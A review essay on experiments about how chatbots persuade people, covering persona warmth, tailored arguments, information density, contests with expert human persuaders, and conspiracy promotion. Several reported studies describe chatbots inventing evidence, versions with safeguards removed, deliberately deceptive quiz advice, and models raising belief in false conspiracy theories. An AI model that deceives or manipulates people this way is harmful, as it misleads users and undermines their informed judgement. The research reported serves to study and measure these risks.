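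Sasaki and Inaba conclude that people conform to an AI agent that accepts persuasion, but comparison with the group that had no second agent, Yuu, makes this less clear. Attitudes changed about 0.27 points more with a friendly Yuu who accepted persuasion than without Yuu, but this difference was not significant. They changed slightly less than without Yuu when Yuu accepted persuasion but had no friendly chat. The only reliable difference from the group without Yuu was that an unconvinced Yuu reduced persuasion.

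Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) list audience reactions among the cues that people can use without thinking about the arguments. A listener might reason that if somebody else in the same position has doubts, the advice can't be very good. But the unconvinced Yuu also raised more objections, because it kept expressing doubts for all five turns, while the persuaded one stopped after two. People who thought carefully about every message might therefore have changed their minds less because of the extra objections. An agent that announced whether it was convinced, without saying why, would test the cue more cleanly.

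The effect of the friendly chat comes closest to a persona effect, although the friendly agent did not make the argument. When Yuu gave in, having chatted first added 0.425 points to attitude change (p < 0.01). It made no significant difference to how persuasive people found the arguing agent, which is another case where ratings and attitudes did not change together. The effect may be due to friendliness, or to the topic of the chat, because participants had just spent five turns discussing a habit they were bad at and may have been more ready to improve another.

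The measurements also have weaknesses. Participants reported how they ate before the conversation, and afterwards they reported how they would like to eat. People tend to think they will eat better, so the difference between the two answers exaggerates persuasion in every group, though this shouldn't affect comparisons between groups. Participants had also practised judging whether an agent had been persuaded, and before the final question they reread the conversation and rated their own acceptance turn by turn, so by then many could probably guess what the experiment was about.

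### Was the debate high or low elaboration?

The elaboration likelihood model's prediction for Eder and colleagues' study depends on how hard the participants were thinking, which nobody measured. If they were thinking little, a warmer chatbot should have persuaded them more, so the main result counts against the model, or at least against extroversion as a cue. If they were thinking hard, the model predicts little or no difference.

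Eder and colleagues' participants had reasons to think carefully. They had to write replies, and those who disagreed had to counter each new argument. They also knew that they were about to discuss the topic. Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, created high involvement by telling people they would later discuss a topic, and a communicator's likability made no difference to them.

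There are also reasons to doubt it. The researchers assigned the topics and deliberately chose ones with low stakes. Most participants had nothing to gain or lose, and half of them finished the entire survey in under ten minutes. Preparing to defend an opinion in front of other people probably makes people think harder than typing to a chatbot does.

People most likely varied a lot in how carefully they thought about the arguments, with most somewhere in the middle. In that range, a warm persona might mainly make people pay more attention. Eder and colleagues' experiment cannot show this because it did not vary argument quality. GPT-5's arguments were probably good enough that extra attention would have made them more persuasive, but the equal shifts in opinion give no sign of this.

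Even if everyone was thinking hard, the result would only weakly support the model without a comparison group who were thinking less. An extroverted manner might not persuade people however much or little they thought. The result is also unsurprising because most participants already had opinions, and Kumkale and colleagues found that even credibility has less influence on such people.

The 124 participants with exactly neutral scores would be a better group to test for a cue effect, although some may have had carefully balanced views. With about 62 per personality, the test would probably miss a difference smaller than about 0.3 points.

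The conversations could provide some evidence of thought. DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant argued back more. People who had read the strong warning about bias wrote more and argued more, so they don't seem to have dismissed the source and stopped thinking. Researchers could score Eder and colleagues' transcripts in the same way. But a chatbot's personality may affect how much people argue, so it would be better to set elaboration in advance, as in the 1981 examination experiment.

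## Do warmth, authority and emotional tone change people's decisions?

In four experiments published in 2026, people talked to a chatbot and then decided how much to give to charity, whether to approve a budget, how to divide time or money, or how to rank stocks. The chatbot's warmth, authority or emotional tone rarely made a clear difference to these decisions. Eder and colleagues similarly found that extroversion made no difference to opinions, but researchers have to test decisions separately because someone can become less sure of an opinion and still act on it, or give money without changing any opinion.

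### Eight personas asking for a donation

Genç and colleagues recruited 360 people in the UK and the European Union who had given to charity before. Each spent three minutes chatting with GPT-4o, which played Alex, a fundraiser for an invented wildlife charity. Alex was optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational, which made eight personas. Participants then imagined they had €10 to spare and said how much they would give to the charity.

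The researchers predicted that the optimistic, authoritative and emotional personas would raise more money, but none of these predictions came true. Donations did not differ reliably across the eight personas (p = .07). When the researchers looked at each dimension separately, the only sign of an effect was that the pessimistic personas raised slightly more money (p = .05).

| Comparison | People who recognised the trait | Donations | Ratings of Alex (1–5) |
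|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic against optimistic | 89% | Slightly higher | Trust 0.22 lower, competence 0.37 lower |
| Authoritative against submissive | 59% | No detectable difference | Benevolence 0.21 lower |
| Rational against emotional | 74% | No detectable difference | Competence 0.36 higher |

The recognition rates come from a separate group of 193 people, who chatted with the same personas and then said which kind they had met. Only about 24% recognised the optimistic submissive personas as submissive, perhaps because cheerfulness sounds confident. In a word count of sample replies, the authoritative and submissive versions also differed little, except that the submissive ones used words like "I" and "me" more. The experiment was therefore a weak test of authority. The contrast between emotional and rational personas was clearer overall, but fewer than half of the people who met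 a pessimistic rational persona recognised it as rational.

Participants clearly perceived the pessimism, so that comparison is the most informative of the three. People donated about 0.2 standard deviations more to the pessimistic personas, but the difference would not be statistically significant after a standard correction for testing three dimensions. Genç and colleagues overstate the result when they write at one point that people donated "significantly more" to these personas.

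Even if the difference is real, it may not be due to tone. The optimistic personas were prompted to focus on success stories, and the pessimistic ones to focus on loss and death and never mention hope. The pessimistic, submissive and emotional persona was also told to believe that it was too late for donations to matter. These are different claims about wildlife and about what a donation can achieve, so careful donors may have responded to them as arguments.

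Genç and colleagues suggest that the pessimistic personas may have made people feel bad, and that people may have given money to feel better. Participants who had met a pessimistic Alex reported feeling worse, by 1.85 points on a nine-point scale. But across all participants, those who reported feeling better gave more, by about €0.52 for each point. This does not rule out the explanation, because participants reported their feelings after donating, and donors should have felt better by then if giving relieves a bad mood. The researchers did not test whether mood accounted for the difference in donations.

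### Does trust make people give?

Each extra point of trust in Alex was associated with €0.97 more in donations, and each extra point of perceived competence with €0.92 more. Genç and colleagues conclude that the personas influenced decisions indirectly, by shaping perceptions like these.

That conclusion does not follow from the correlation, because nobody randomly assigned people to trust Alex. Participants also rated Alex after deciding how much to give. Someone who had just promised €8 had a reason to describe the fundraiser as trustworthy, so the giving may have caused the trust. Differences between people could also produce the correlation. A person who loves animals may give more to a wildlife charity and think better of its fundraiser, whatever the fundraiser's persona.

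The randomised part of the experiment gives a rough check. The pessimistic personas lowered trust by 0.22 points and competence by 0.37. If the correlations reflected cause and effect, donations should have fallen by about €0.55 (0.22 × 0.97 + 0.37 × 0.92), but they rose slightly. Pessimism might have increased giving in some other way, such as by making the need seem more urgent, by enough to outweigh the loss of trust.

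Researchers could test whether trust matters by giving randomly chosen participants a good reason to trust the chatbot, such as an independent check of its past claims, while keeping the chatbot the same for everyone.

### A friendly assistant that persuaded people less

The personas in the charity experiment changed what Alex said as well as how Alex said it. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, avoided much of this problem by writing the arguments in advance. Their 407 UK participants read about a fictional city planning a flood barrier. Experts had identified risks in the project and recommended a budget to deal with them, which would leave less money for other public services. Participants said whether they would approve the budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100.

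They then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. It used the same scripted counterarguments with everyone and never told people what to decide. The neutral version answered each question with one sentence, three bullet points and a suggestion to look at the budget again. The warm version added emojis and a greeting that praised the question. A third version kept the neutral tone but mentioned the participant's job, studies or hobbies and drew analogies from them. The fourth was warm and used the participant's background. Afterwards, participants answered the questions about the budget and the experts again.

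| Assistant | Fall in confidence in the experts | Approvers who switched to rejecting the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.5 points | 60% |
| Warm | 4.0 points | 58% |
| Neutral, with references to background | 4.4 points | 54% |
| Warm, with references to background | 8.2 points | 56% |

The neutral assistant was the most persuasive. Warmth alone reduced the shift in confidence by 7 to 8 points, depending on the analysis, and references to the user's background alone reduced it by about the same amount. Using both brought the shift back to roughly the neutral level. The remaining gap of 3.6 points was not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval includes a gap of up to 10 points.

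Decisions did not differ detectably between the four versions. After the conversation, 57% of the people who had approved the budget rejected it, while only 9.5% of those who had rejected it switched to approval. The assistant therefore seems to have persuaded many people, whatever its manner. But only 291 participants had approved the budget at first, so the experiment could reliably detect a difference between the warm and neutral versions only if it was about 16 percentage points or more. A fall of a few points in confidence would probably change far fewer decisions than that, so warmth may have had an effect on decisions that was too small for the experiment to detect.

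The friendly assistant was less persuasive than the neutral one, unless it also referred to the user's background. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an appealing persona persuades people who know and care little about a topic. Participants had never heard of the flood barrier, and nothing in their lives depended on it. Kumkale and colleagues' results for credibility and Chaiken's for likability both suggest that the speaker should influence such people most.

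### Why might friendliness have backfired?

Warmth alone reduced persuasion, and so did references to the user's background alone, but the two together did not clearly reduce it. A good explanation has to account for all three results. Yazan and colleagues offer several possible explanations but did not test them.

People may resist when they notice an attempt to persuade them, and the praise and personal references may have looked like sales techniques. Participants had reason to be suspicious of an assistant that called their question great when the researchers had supplied it. Suspicion should have lowered ratings of the assistant's honesty. On a scale of honesty, lack of bias and integrity, the neutral version scored 5.09 out of 7 and the others between 4.79 and 4.87. The difference is in the expected direction but could easily be due to chance. A warm assistant that also mentions the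 user's job should arouse the most suspicion, yet it was more persuasive than an assistant with either cue alone.

Another possibility is that friendliness made the assistant seem less competent. Psychologists often treat warmth and competence as the two main dimensions on which people judge others, and one can change without the other. In Genç and colleagues' experiment, the rational personas seemed more competent but no more trustworthy, and the submissive ones seemed slightly more benevolent but no less competent. Emojis might make an assistant seem kinder but less able to judge a flood budget. *Ambivalent Stereotypes and Persuasion* found that when people were motivated to be accurate, human sources who seemed competent but cold persuaded them more than sources who seemed warm but incompetent.

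Yazan and colleagues can't show whether this happened in their experiment. They call the scale just described "competent trust", but its questions are about honesty and bias, not ability. The explanation also doesn't fit the other versions of the assistant well. The neutral assistant that referred to people's backgrounds was still less persuasive even though it used no emojis, while the fourth version used emojis and did fairly well.

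The references to people's backgrounds may also have diluted the arguments, since irrelevant information can weaken the effect of relevant information. They added about 21 words to an answer of about 98 but no new information about the budget, and their effect was no longer significant when the researchers adjusted for length. However, warmth did not make the answers longer, and the fourth version had the same 21 extra words as the third. Dilution could therefore explain why references to background were unhelpful on their own, but not the whole pattern.

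The neutral assistant may already have been warm enough. People who used a neutral-toned version rated its warmth 4.5 out of 7 on average, above the middle of the scale. This would explain why adding warmth did not help, but not why it would do harm.

Yazan and colleagues also suggest that personal references suit a warm assistant and clash with a neutral one. Only this explanation of theirs directly addresses why the combination did better. It explains less clearly why a warm assistant without personal references did badly, since few people would find such an assistant strange.

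The elaboration likelihood model suggests that warmth or personal references could also have made participants read the arguments more carefully, if they were already thinking a moderate amount. They may have been, because they had to ask the assistant a set of questions and knew they would be tested on some details. The arguments were opinions without factual evidence, so closer reading might have made them less convincing. But nobody measured how carefully people read or had a separate group rate the arguments. If this explanation is right, the fourth version should have been the least persuasive, because it used both cues and people would have read it most carefully.

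Since no explanation fits all three results well, some of the pattern may be due to chance. The comparisons in which warmth and background references backfired have p values of .022 and .025, and both depend on the neutral group's large shift. A single test of whether the four averages differ, calculated from the published means and standard deviations, gives a p value of about .08. If the neutral group included a few extra people who were easy to persuade, by chance, both cues would seem to have backfired.

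The experiment is better evidence that warmth failed to help than that it does harm. When the assistant did not refer to people's backgrounds, the 95% confidence interval for warmth ran from 1 to 14 points less persuasion, so a sizeable benefit is unlikely. When it referred to their backgrounds, warmth increased the shift by 4 points, but this was not statistically significant, and the true effect could have been zero or as large as 10 points. In both cases, the warm assistant used emojis and praised every question. A warm chatbot that listened well or showed concern might affect people differently. The assistant's arguments were also scripted, which prevented the kinds of mistakes that warmth training can cause.

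### Giving a chatbot a role and a personality

A persona is only part of what shapes a chatbot's messages. In their knowledge-based persuasion model, Vonschallen and colleagues divide the information available to a chatbot into three kinds. Self-knowledge covers the chatbot's own role, personality and abilities, user-knowledge covers the person it is talking to, and context-knowledge covers everything else about the situation, including the topic. The chatbot may get this information from its training or its prompt. According to their model, the information affects how the chatbot tries to persuade, which affects how the user responds.

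The elaboration likelihood model mostly describes the listener's side of persuasion, so it is compatible with the newer model. The newer model is useful here because it separates a chatbot's persona from the information the chatbot needs to personalise its messages or make good arguments.

In *Knowledge is power?*, Vonschallen, Thür and colleagues tested a simplified version of this model with 113 people, most of them in Germany or Switzerland. Participants made decisions about fitness, nutrition and investment, each time dividing their time or money among three options. For fitness, the options were cardio, strength and flexibility training. A chatbot called Charlie then argued for whichever option they had given the least, and they could change their minds. The researchers measured how far participants moved towards Charlie's suggestion, as a percentage of the furthest they could have moved.

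Some versions of Charlie had instructions to be extroverted, conscientious, emotionally stable, expressive, and assertive but respectful. Others had information about the participant or details of the options, and some had more than one of these additions. Participants moved an average of 6.4% of the possible distance after talking to the basic version. The average was 10.3% with only the personality added, 11.0% with only information about the participant, and 9.3% with only details of the options.

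The role and personality increased movement by an estimated 7.3 percentage points, but the effect was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 15.9, p = .099). The researchers warn that this may be because the experiment had too little statistical power or because the personality was not distinct enough. Information about the user had an estimated effect of 8.7 points, which was significant (p = .022). The two estimates are too close to conclude from this experiment that information about the user matters and personality doesn't.

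In an alternative analysis, the researchers left out a questionnaire about Charlie's body language, which was shown in short videos of a robot. The part of the personality's effect that people's ratings of Charlie and its messages did not explain then became significant (p = .035), but the total effect was still not significant (p = .055). The researchers tried this and several other models after seeing the data, so the result is a reason to run a larger experiment but not strong evidence that the personality worked.

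The persona also changed Charlie's tactics. In a sample of conversations, versions with a personality recommended a specific change in 49% of their messages, compared with 31% for the others. They also gave more compliments (41% versus 30%). If the personality did persuade people, it may have done so because Charlie asked for a change more often. The basic version may also have been friendly and outgoing by default, which would make any effect of personality harder to find.

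People tended to move further when Charlie gave them more compliments. As with trust and donations, causation may run the other way. Vonschallen and colleagues noticed that Charlie usually complimented people who were already going along with its suggestion and expressed understanding to those who resisted.

### Matching the chatbot's style or its arguments to the user

Charlie's persona was the same for everyone, but Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, adjusted their chatbot's style to each user and separately adjusted its arguments. They asked 240 American investors to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments, using information about real companies with the names removed. The information supported more than one sensible ranking. Participants then discussed their choice with GPT-5.4, which argued for a ranking the researchers had assigned in advance,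 and ranked the companies again.

The chatbot matched its style to the personalities of half the participants, for example by using exclamation marks and emojis with very extroverted people. It used a flat tone with the other half. The researchers also randomly chose half the participants to receive arguments tailored to their values and to circumstances such as age, income, occupation and household. The chatbot used the same facts about the companies and the same sequence of arguments with everyone.

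| Outcome | Flat style | Matched style | Untailored arguments | Tailored arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who changed their ranking | 41% | 53% | 35% | 59% |
| Average movement towards the chatbot's ranking (4 at most) | 1.25 | 1.22 | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Shift in stated likelihood of investing towards the chatbot's view (200 at most) | 29.2 | 25.8 | 27.4 | 27.6 |
| Feeling of having been influenced (1–7) | 4.79 | 4.86 | 4.46 | 5.20 |

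Tailored arguments made people more likely to change their ranking and moved them further towards the chatbot's. More people also changed their ranking when the style matched, but this difference was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes. These changes also did not bring people closer to the chatbot's ranking on average. Eder and colleagues likewise found no persuasive benefit from matching a chatbot's personality to the user's.

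The comparison between style and arguments isn't entirely fair, because participants noticed the tailored arguments much more than the matched style. Tailoring the arguments raised ratings of how well the chatbot's recommendations fitted the person from 3.4 to 5.6 out of 7. Matching the style raised ratings of how well its communication style fitted them only from 4.7 to 5.2. A more obvious style match might have had a larger effect. The experiment also compared a matched style with a flat one, so it can't show whether a warm or authoritative style would persuade people more in general.

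Tailoring the arguments changed how participants ranked the companies but, oddly, not how likely they said they were to invest in each one. They rated that likelihood before and after the conversation, and their ratings shifted towards the chatbot's view by almost exactly the same amount with and without tailoring. A replication should check whether tailoring affects more than rankings.

Neither kind of personalisation detectably changed how likable, intelligent or trustworthy people found the chatbot. People who received tailored arguments felt that the chatbot had influenced them more, so they seem to have been partly aware of the effect. Rahman and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Ruijten, in which a dominant system persuaded people more although they liked it less. In that experiment, matching the system's style to the user's personality made people think better of it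 without making it more persuasive.

If style works as a cue, it should matter most to people who know little about investing. Rahman and colleagues found no sign of this when they compared less and more experienced investors, but a study of 240 people could easily miss such a difference. The less experienced group did feel more influenced by the chatbot overall. They also tended to move further towards its ranking, although that difference was not significant after correction.

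Rahman and colleagues' results seem to conflict with those of Yazan and colleagues, who found that a neutral assistant became less persuasive when it referred to the user's background. The difference may be whether the personal details were relevant to the decision. An analogy from cooking might help a chef understand a flood barrier, but it doesn't help them decide how large the budget should be. Age and income affect which stocks suit a person; for example, someone with decades until retirement has time to wait for a risky company to grow. Under the elaboration likelihood model, relevant details like these can be part of an argument, so they could persuade people who were thinking carefully. Neither experiment measured how carefully people were thinking, so this explanation still needs a direct test. Researchers could keep the decision the same and vary only whether the personal details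 are relevant to it.

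## What does the persuading when a chatbot changes minds?

A chatbot can change many people's minds even when its personality makes little difference, as Yazan and colleagues' assistant did with the flood-barrier budget. Presumably something in its messages persuaded them. In much larger experiments, the best predictor of persuasion has been information density, the number of factual claims in a conversation.

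### Training, prompting and the number of claims

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues with 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a policy position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation of two to ten turns. The researchers compared participants' final ratings with those of a control group who had no persuasive conversation. The average effect was about 9 points, and the table shows how much various changes to the model added to its effect.

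| Change to the model | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Picking the most promising of 12 or more draft replies (open models) | 2.32 |
| The same method (companies' finished models) | 0.63 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times more computing power in its original training | 1.59 |
| Personalising its messages | 0.43 |
| Training it to imitate persuasive conversations | 0.26 (not significant) |

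For the first method, the researchers trained a second model to predict how much each draft reply would persuade the listener, and the chatbot sent the draft with the highest score. Hackenburg and colleagues found that this raised persuasion from about 6 points to 9 on one small Llama model. The largest gain they reported from training was 51%. Telling the model to use facts, rather than simply to be as persuasive as it could, raised persuasion by 27%, from 8.34 to 10.60 points.

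The researchers did not vary the chatbot's persona, but some of their other instructions were similar to assigning one. These included deep canvassing, in which a persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging them, and moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. Both did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. The researchers caution that these strategies may work better when humans use them, since people may see an AI as less empathetic.

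Instructions that produced more factual claims also persuaded people more, by about 0.30 points for each extra claim. The correlation was 0.77, but it is based on only eight instructions, and its 95% interval is wide, from 0.09 to 0.99. Across all the conditions in the three experiments, information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion.

The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions moved people 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4, and made 22.5 claims per conversation, compared with an average of 5.6. At 0.30 points per claim, the 17 extra claims would account for about 5 of the extra 6.5 points. But the researchers did not vary the number of claims on its own, and a model told to use evidence may also choose more relevant arguments or sound more certain.

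Accuracy tended to fall as persuasion rose. Overall, fact-checking rated 81% of the claims as accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

These falsehoods may have been a by-product of making more claims rather than what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to fabricate information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. This was a weak test, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

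### A contest with expert persuaders

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with human persuaders across four experiments and 18,978 conversations. In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for one of ten UK policies. Listeners did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI. The human persuaders competed for cash bonuses, of up to £1,000 for all but the random members of the public.

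| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. For the coaching, they practised against the AI, saw which of their earlier conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they made 54% more factual claims, but their improvement of 1.0 point was not statistically significant. The 54% increase was only about 1.6 extra claims per conversation, which at 0.30 points each would have added about half a point, so the result does not count against information density as an explanation.

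The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Under those limits, the AI also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37.

People rated the slower AI 7.5 points more human on a 100-point scale, but it persuaded them less. Their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they learned were each about 12 points lower. They also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, by 6 to 7 points. The restriction therefore changed more than the amount of information, and a less pleasant conversation may explain some of the lost persuasion. However, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did.

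A chatbot may also persuade by sounding confident, which a persona could easily make it do. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* linked Claude's advantage over people in a quiz to its use of words like "completely" and "totally". But in the contest with experts, the AI used fewer such words than the human persuaders, and adjusting for these words did not reduce its lead.

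In the fourth experiment, people talked about Save the Children and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Claude gave concrete facts about what a donation achieves and raised about 15 pence more per person than professional fundraisers did. The fundraisers chose their own approach, so the result does not show whether the facts made the difference.

### Does conversation make people think harder?

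If people think harder about arguments they have to answer, a conversation might persuade them more than a message they only read. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, tested this in two experiments with Americans, 1,862 on immigration and 1,819 on political and social views in school classrooms. GPT-4 argued against the view each person already held, or for a set or random side if they had none. It used one of four methods:

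- a single general message;
- a single message tailored to the person's background and opinions;
- a six-turn conversation in which it presented arguments;
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which it asked questions to bring out the person's own doubts and added no arguments.

Most of these moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points compared with control groups, who read or talked about board games. The conversation with arguments had no clear advantage over the general message. The motivational interview was often the weakest method and had no detectable effect on views about immigration.

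The elaboration likelihood model predicts that thinking harder makes people easier to persuade only when the arguments are strong. Argyle and colleagues suggest that the model may need revising, but they did not vary argument quality. Their participants were mostly hearing the other side's case, so some may have used any extra thought to find objections. Argyle and colleagues intended the conversation to increase elaboration, but they do not report measuring whether it did.

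Their result also seems to conflict with Hackenburg and colleagues, who found that conversation moved people more than a 200-word message did, by 2.94 points for GPT-4o and 3.60 points for GPT-4.5. They describe these gains as 41% and 52%, though the first looks closer to 48%, since the message alone moved people 6.1 points. More than a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later.

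Part of the conflict may be statistical. Argyle and colleagues estimate that their experiments could reliably detect only differences larger than about 1.5 points. If conversation had increased the effects in those experiments by 41% to 52%, the gain would have been between 1 and 2 points, so they might have missed it. But their single messages sometimes did better than the conversations, so an undetected gain is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

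The amount of information may explain more. Conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lasted nine minutes on average, long enough for many more claims than fit in 200 words. Argyle and colleagues' treatments took a few minutes at most, and the main argument was similar in all four. If so, conversation persuades people by giving them more information, whether or not replying makes them think harder. That would also explain why the motivational interview, a conversation without new arguments, had a weak effect.

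The experiments also differed in their models, countries and issues. Opposition to the message is a less likely explanation, because people who initially disagreed changed their views more than average in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

A researcher could separate the effects of information and interaction by having some people talk to a chatbot and others read the chatbot's side of those conversations. Both groups would see the same claims, but only the first group would reply.

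### When the number of arguments is a cue

People who respond to facts may not be examining the arguments. In an experiment published in 1984, Petty and Cacioppo showed that a long list of arguments can persuade people who don't evaluate any of them. Students read three or nine arguments in favor of a comprehensive exam, either all strong or all weak. Some students expected the exam to affect them, and others did not.

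Students whom the exam would not affect used the number of arguments as a peripheral cue, so nine arguments persuaded them more than three, even when all of them were weak. Students whom it would affect looked at what the extra arguments said. Nine strong arguments persuaded them more than three, but adding weak arguments did not help and tended to backfire.

When the arguments are strong, a longer list is more persuasive both to readers who scrutinise the arguments and to readers who just notice how many there are. A chatbot that makes many good arguments should therefore do well with either kind of reader. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate these explanations. They also suggest that a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular reader finds convincing. That would require the reader to consider what the arguments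 say.

Some of their findings fit the idea that information density is a cue. The AI made about 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation, or one every 23 seconds. Few people could check each of them, and such long, fast replies may also give people less chance to counterargue. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

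The AI's lead over human persuaders was also larger among people who knew less about the issue. A cue should work better on people who are less able to judge the arguments, which could explain the larger lead, but these people also had more to learn from the facts.

### Can people tell good evidence from bad?

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. In the first three experiments, which used versions of GPT-4o, about 91% of the theories were rated false in fact-checking. If people could recognise bad evidence during the conversation, the chatbot should have been better at lowering their belief than raising it.

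The table shows how far belief moved on a 0–100 scale and how many of the claims supporting the chatbot's side were false.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise when arguing for the theory | Fall when arguing against it | False claims (for / against) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% / 11.8% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% / 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate claims | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% / 4.0% |

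When the chatbot had permission to invent evidence, it raised belief in the theory about as much as it lowered it. In both of those experiments, people rated its arguments as stronger when it was promoting the theory. This suggests people were bad at noticing fabricated evidence, but it does not show that they failed to think about it. A false argument can still be strong in the elaboration likelihood model's sense. For example, an invented memo in which officials discuss faking an event would be excellent evidence if real. Someone who considers the memo carefully but has no way to check it has good reason to be persuaded.

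There is some evidence that people were responding to content. Instructing the chatbot to use only accurate claims reduced its ability to promote conspiracies by about two-thirds, partly because it failed to argue for the theory in 15% of these conversations and often argued against it. But even when it did argue for the theory, its effect was only 64% of the standard version's. The number of checkable claims relevant to the theory hardly changed, at 12.0 per conversation compared with 12.6. If people had been responding only to the number of claims, persuasion should have fallen very little.

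This comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers recruited people separately for each experiment. The average number of claims also combines conversations for and against the theories, so it could hide a fall in the number of claims supporting them.

Instructing the chatbot to be accurate made a large difference here, whereas permitting it to fabricate made no difference in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiment. The topics may explain this, since there is plenty of real evidence for either side of an ordinary political issue but little for a false conspiracy theory. Accurate facts can still mislead people. The standard chatbot raised belief by 11.5 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. It could do this by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

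There are also some signs that people could partly tell good evidence from bad. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. In the fourth, belief rose least with the least accurate model. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points with 41% of its supporting claims false, Grok 4 by 21 points with 82% false, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16 points with 89% false. This comparison is weak evidence because it covers only three models, which differed in many other ways. The remaining model, GPT-5.2, mostly refused to promote conspiracies and lowered belief even when told to raise it.

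People were also more cautious about what they would share. The proportion who would publicly post in favour of a theory fell by 24 percentage points after a chatbot argued against it, but rose by at most about 9 points after a chatbot argued for it. This gap persisted among people whose beliefs had not moved towards the chatbot's side, so it may reflect concern for their reputation more than a judgement about the evidence.

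The people GPT-4o had misled in the first experiment dropped their new beliefs when another chatbot corrected the false claims. On average, they ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. The elaboration likelihood model predicts that attitudes formed by careful thought will resist attack better, but a careful person should also abandon a belief on learning that the evidence for it was invented. So the reversal is weak evidence of how people formed the belief.

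### Evidence from facts and quiz questions

*Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) provides better evidence that people consider what a chatbot says. The researchers varied how GPT-4 argued against conspiracy theories in conversations with 1,297 people. GPT-4 still reduced belief when its answers were concise, when people knew it was trying to change their minds, and when it offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. It failed only when it had to persuade people without counterevidence.

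The failure of messages without evidence does not settle whether facts persuade through their content or only as a cue, because removing the evidence also removes the impressive list of facts. The success of concise answers is more informative, although a concise answer can still contain several facts. People more inclined towards actively open-minded thinking, which includes willingness to consider evidence against one's own view, also changed their beliefs more. If the facts were only a cue, we would expect them to have less effect on people who think more carefully.

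But evidence isn't always necessary. Yazan and colleagues' assistant seems to have persuaded many people by offering opinions without factual support. Those people were judging a fictional flood barrier, so they had no reasons of their own for the assistant to rebut. People who half-believe a conspiracy theory often have specific reasons, and rebutting those reasons may take specific facts.

The quiz experiment also tests whether people can tell good advice from bad. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and Claude tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. They followed it 89% of the time when it was truthful and 46% of the time when it was deceptive. Quiz takers who worked alone already chose the right answer 70% of the time, so the gap between these figures overstates how well people spot deception.

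Truthful advice raised accuracy by 12 percentage points compared with working alone, and deceptive advice lowered it by 15. But there were more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct, because only 30% of answers were wrong without advice. Truthful advice corrected a net 41% of the wrong answers (12.2 out of 29.8), while deceptive advice spoiled a net 22% of the right ones (15.1 out of 70.2). People therefore somewhat resisted bad advice, but much of that resistance may have come from already knowing the answer.

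People also seemed to learn over the ten questions, becoming less likely to follow Claude when it was wrong but not significantly less likely when it was right. This suggests that they did not simply defer to its long, confident messages.

On balance, the evidence suggests that people respond to the content of a chatbot's claims, even though they often can't tell whether the claims are true. It is less clear how much the sheer number of claims adds, particularly for people who don't care about the topic. Many of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants may not have cared, since they were paid to discuss issues that the researchers had chosen.

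### What would settle the question?

A decisive experiment would repeat Petty and Cacioppo's design with a chatbot. Researchers would have a separate group rate individual claims, then add different kinds of claims to the same short set of good arguments.

| Claims added | If people respond to the number | If people examine the content |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | More persuasion | More persuasion |
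| Weak | More persuasion | No gain, or less persuasion |
| True but irrelevant | More persuasion | No gain, or less persuasion |

Only the second and third rows can separate the two explanations, but most chatbot experiments resemble the first because the models' task is to make a good case. Researchers should assign some people to topics that affect them personally and others to topics that don't, because each explanation could be right for different people. They should also keep message length constant, because a longer message can itself be a cue.

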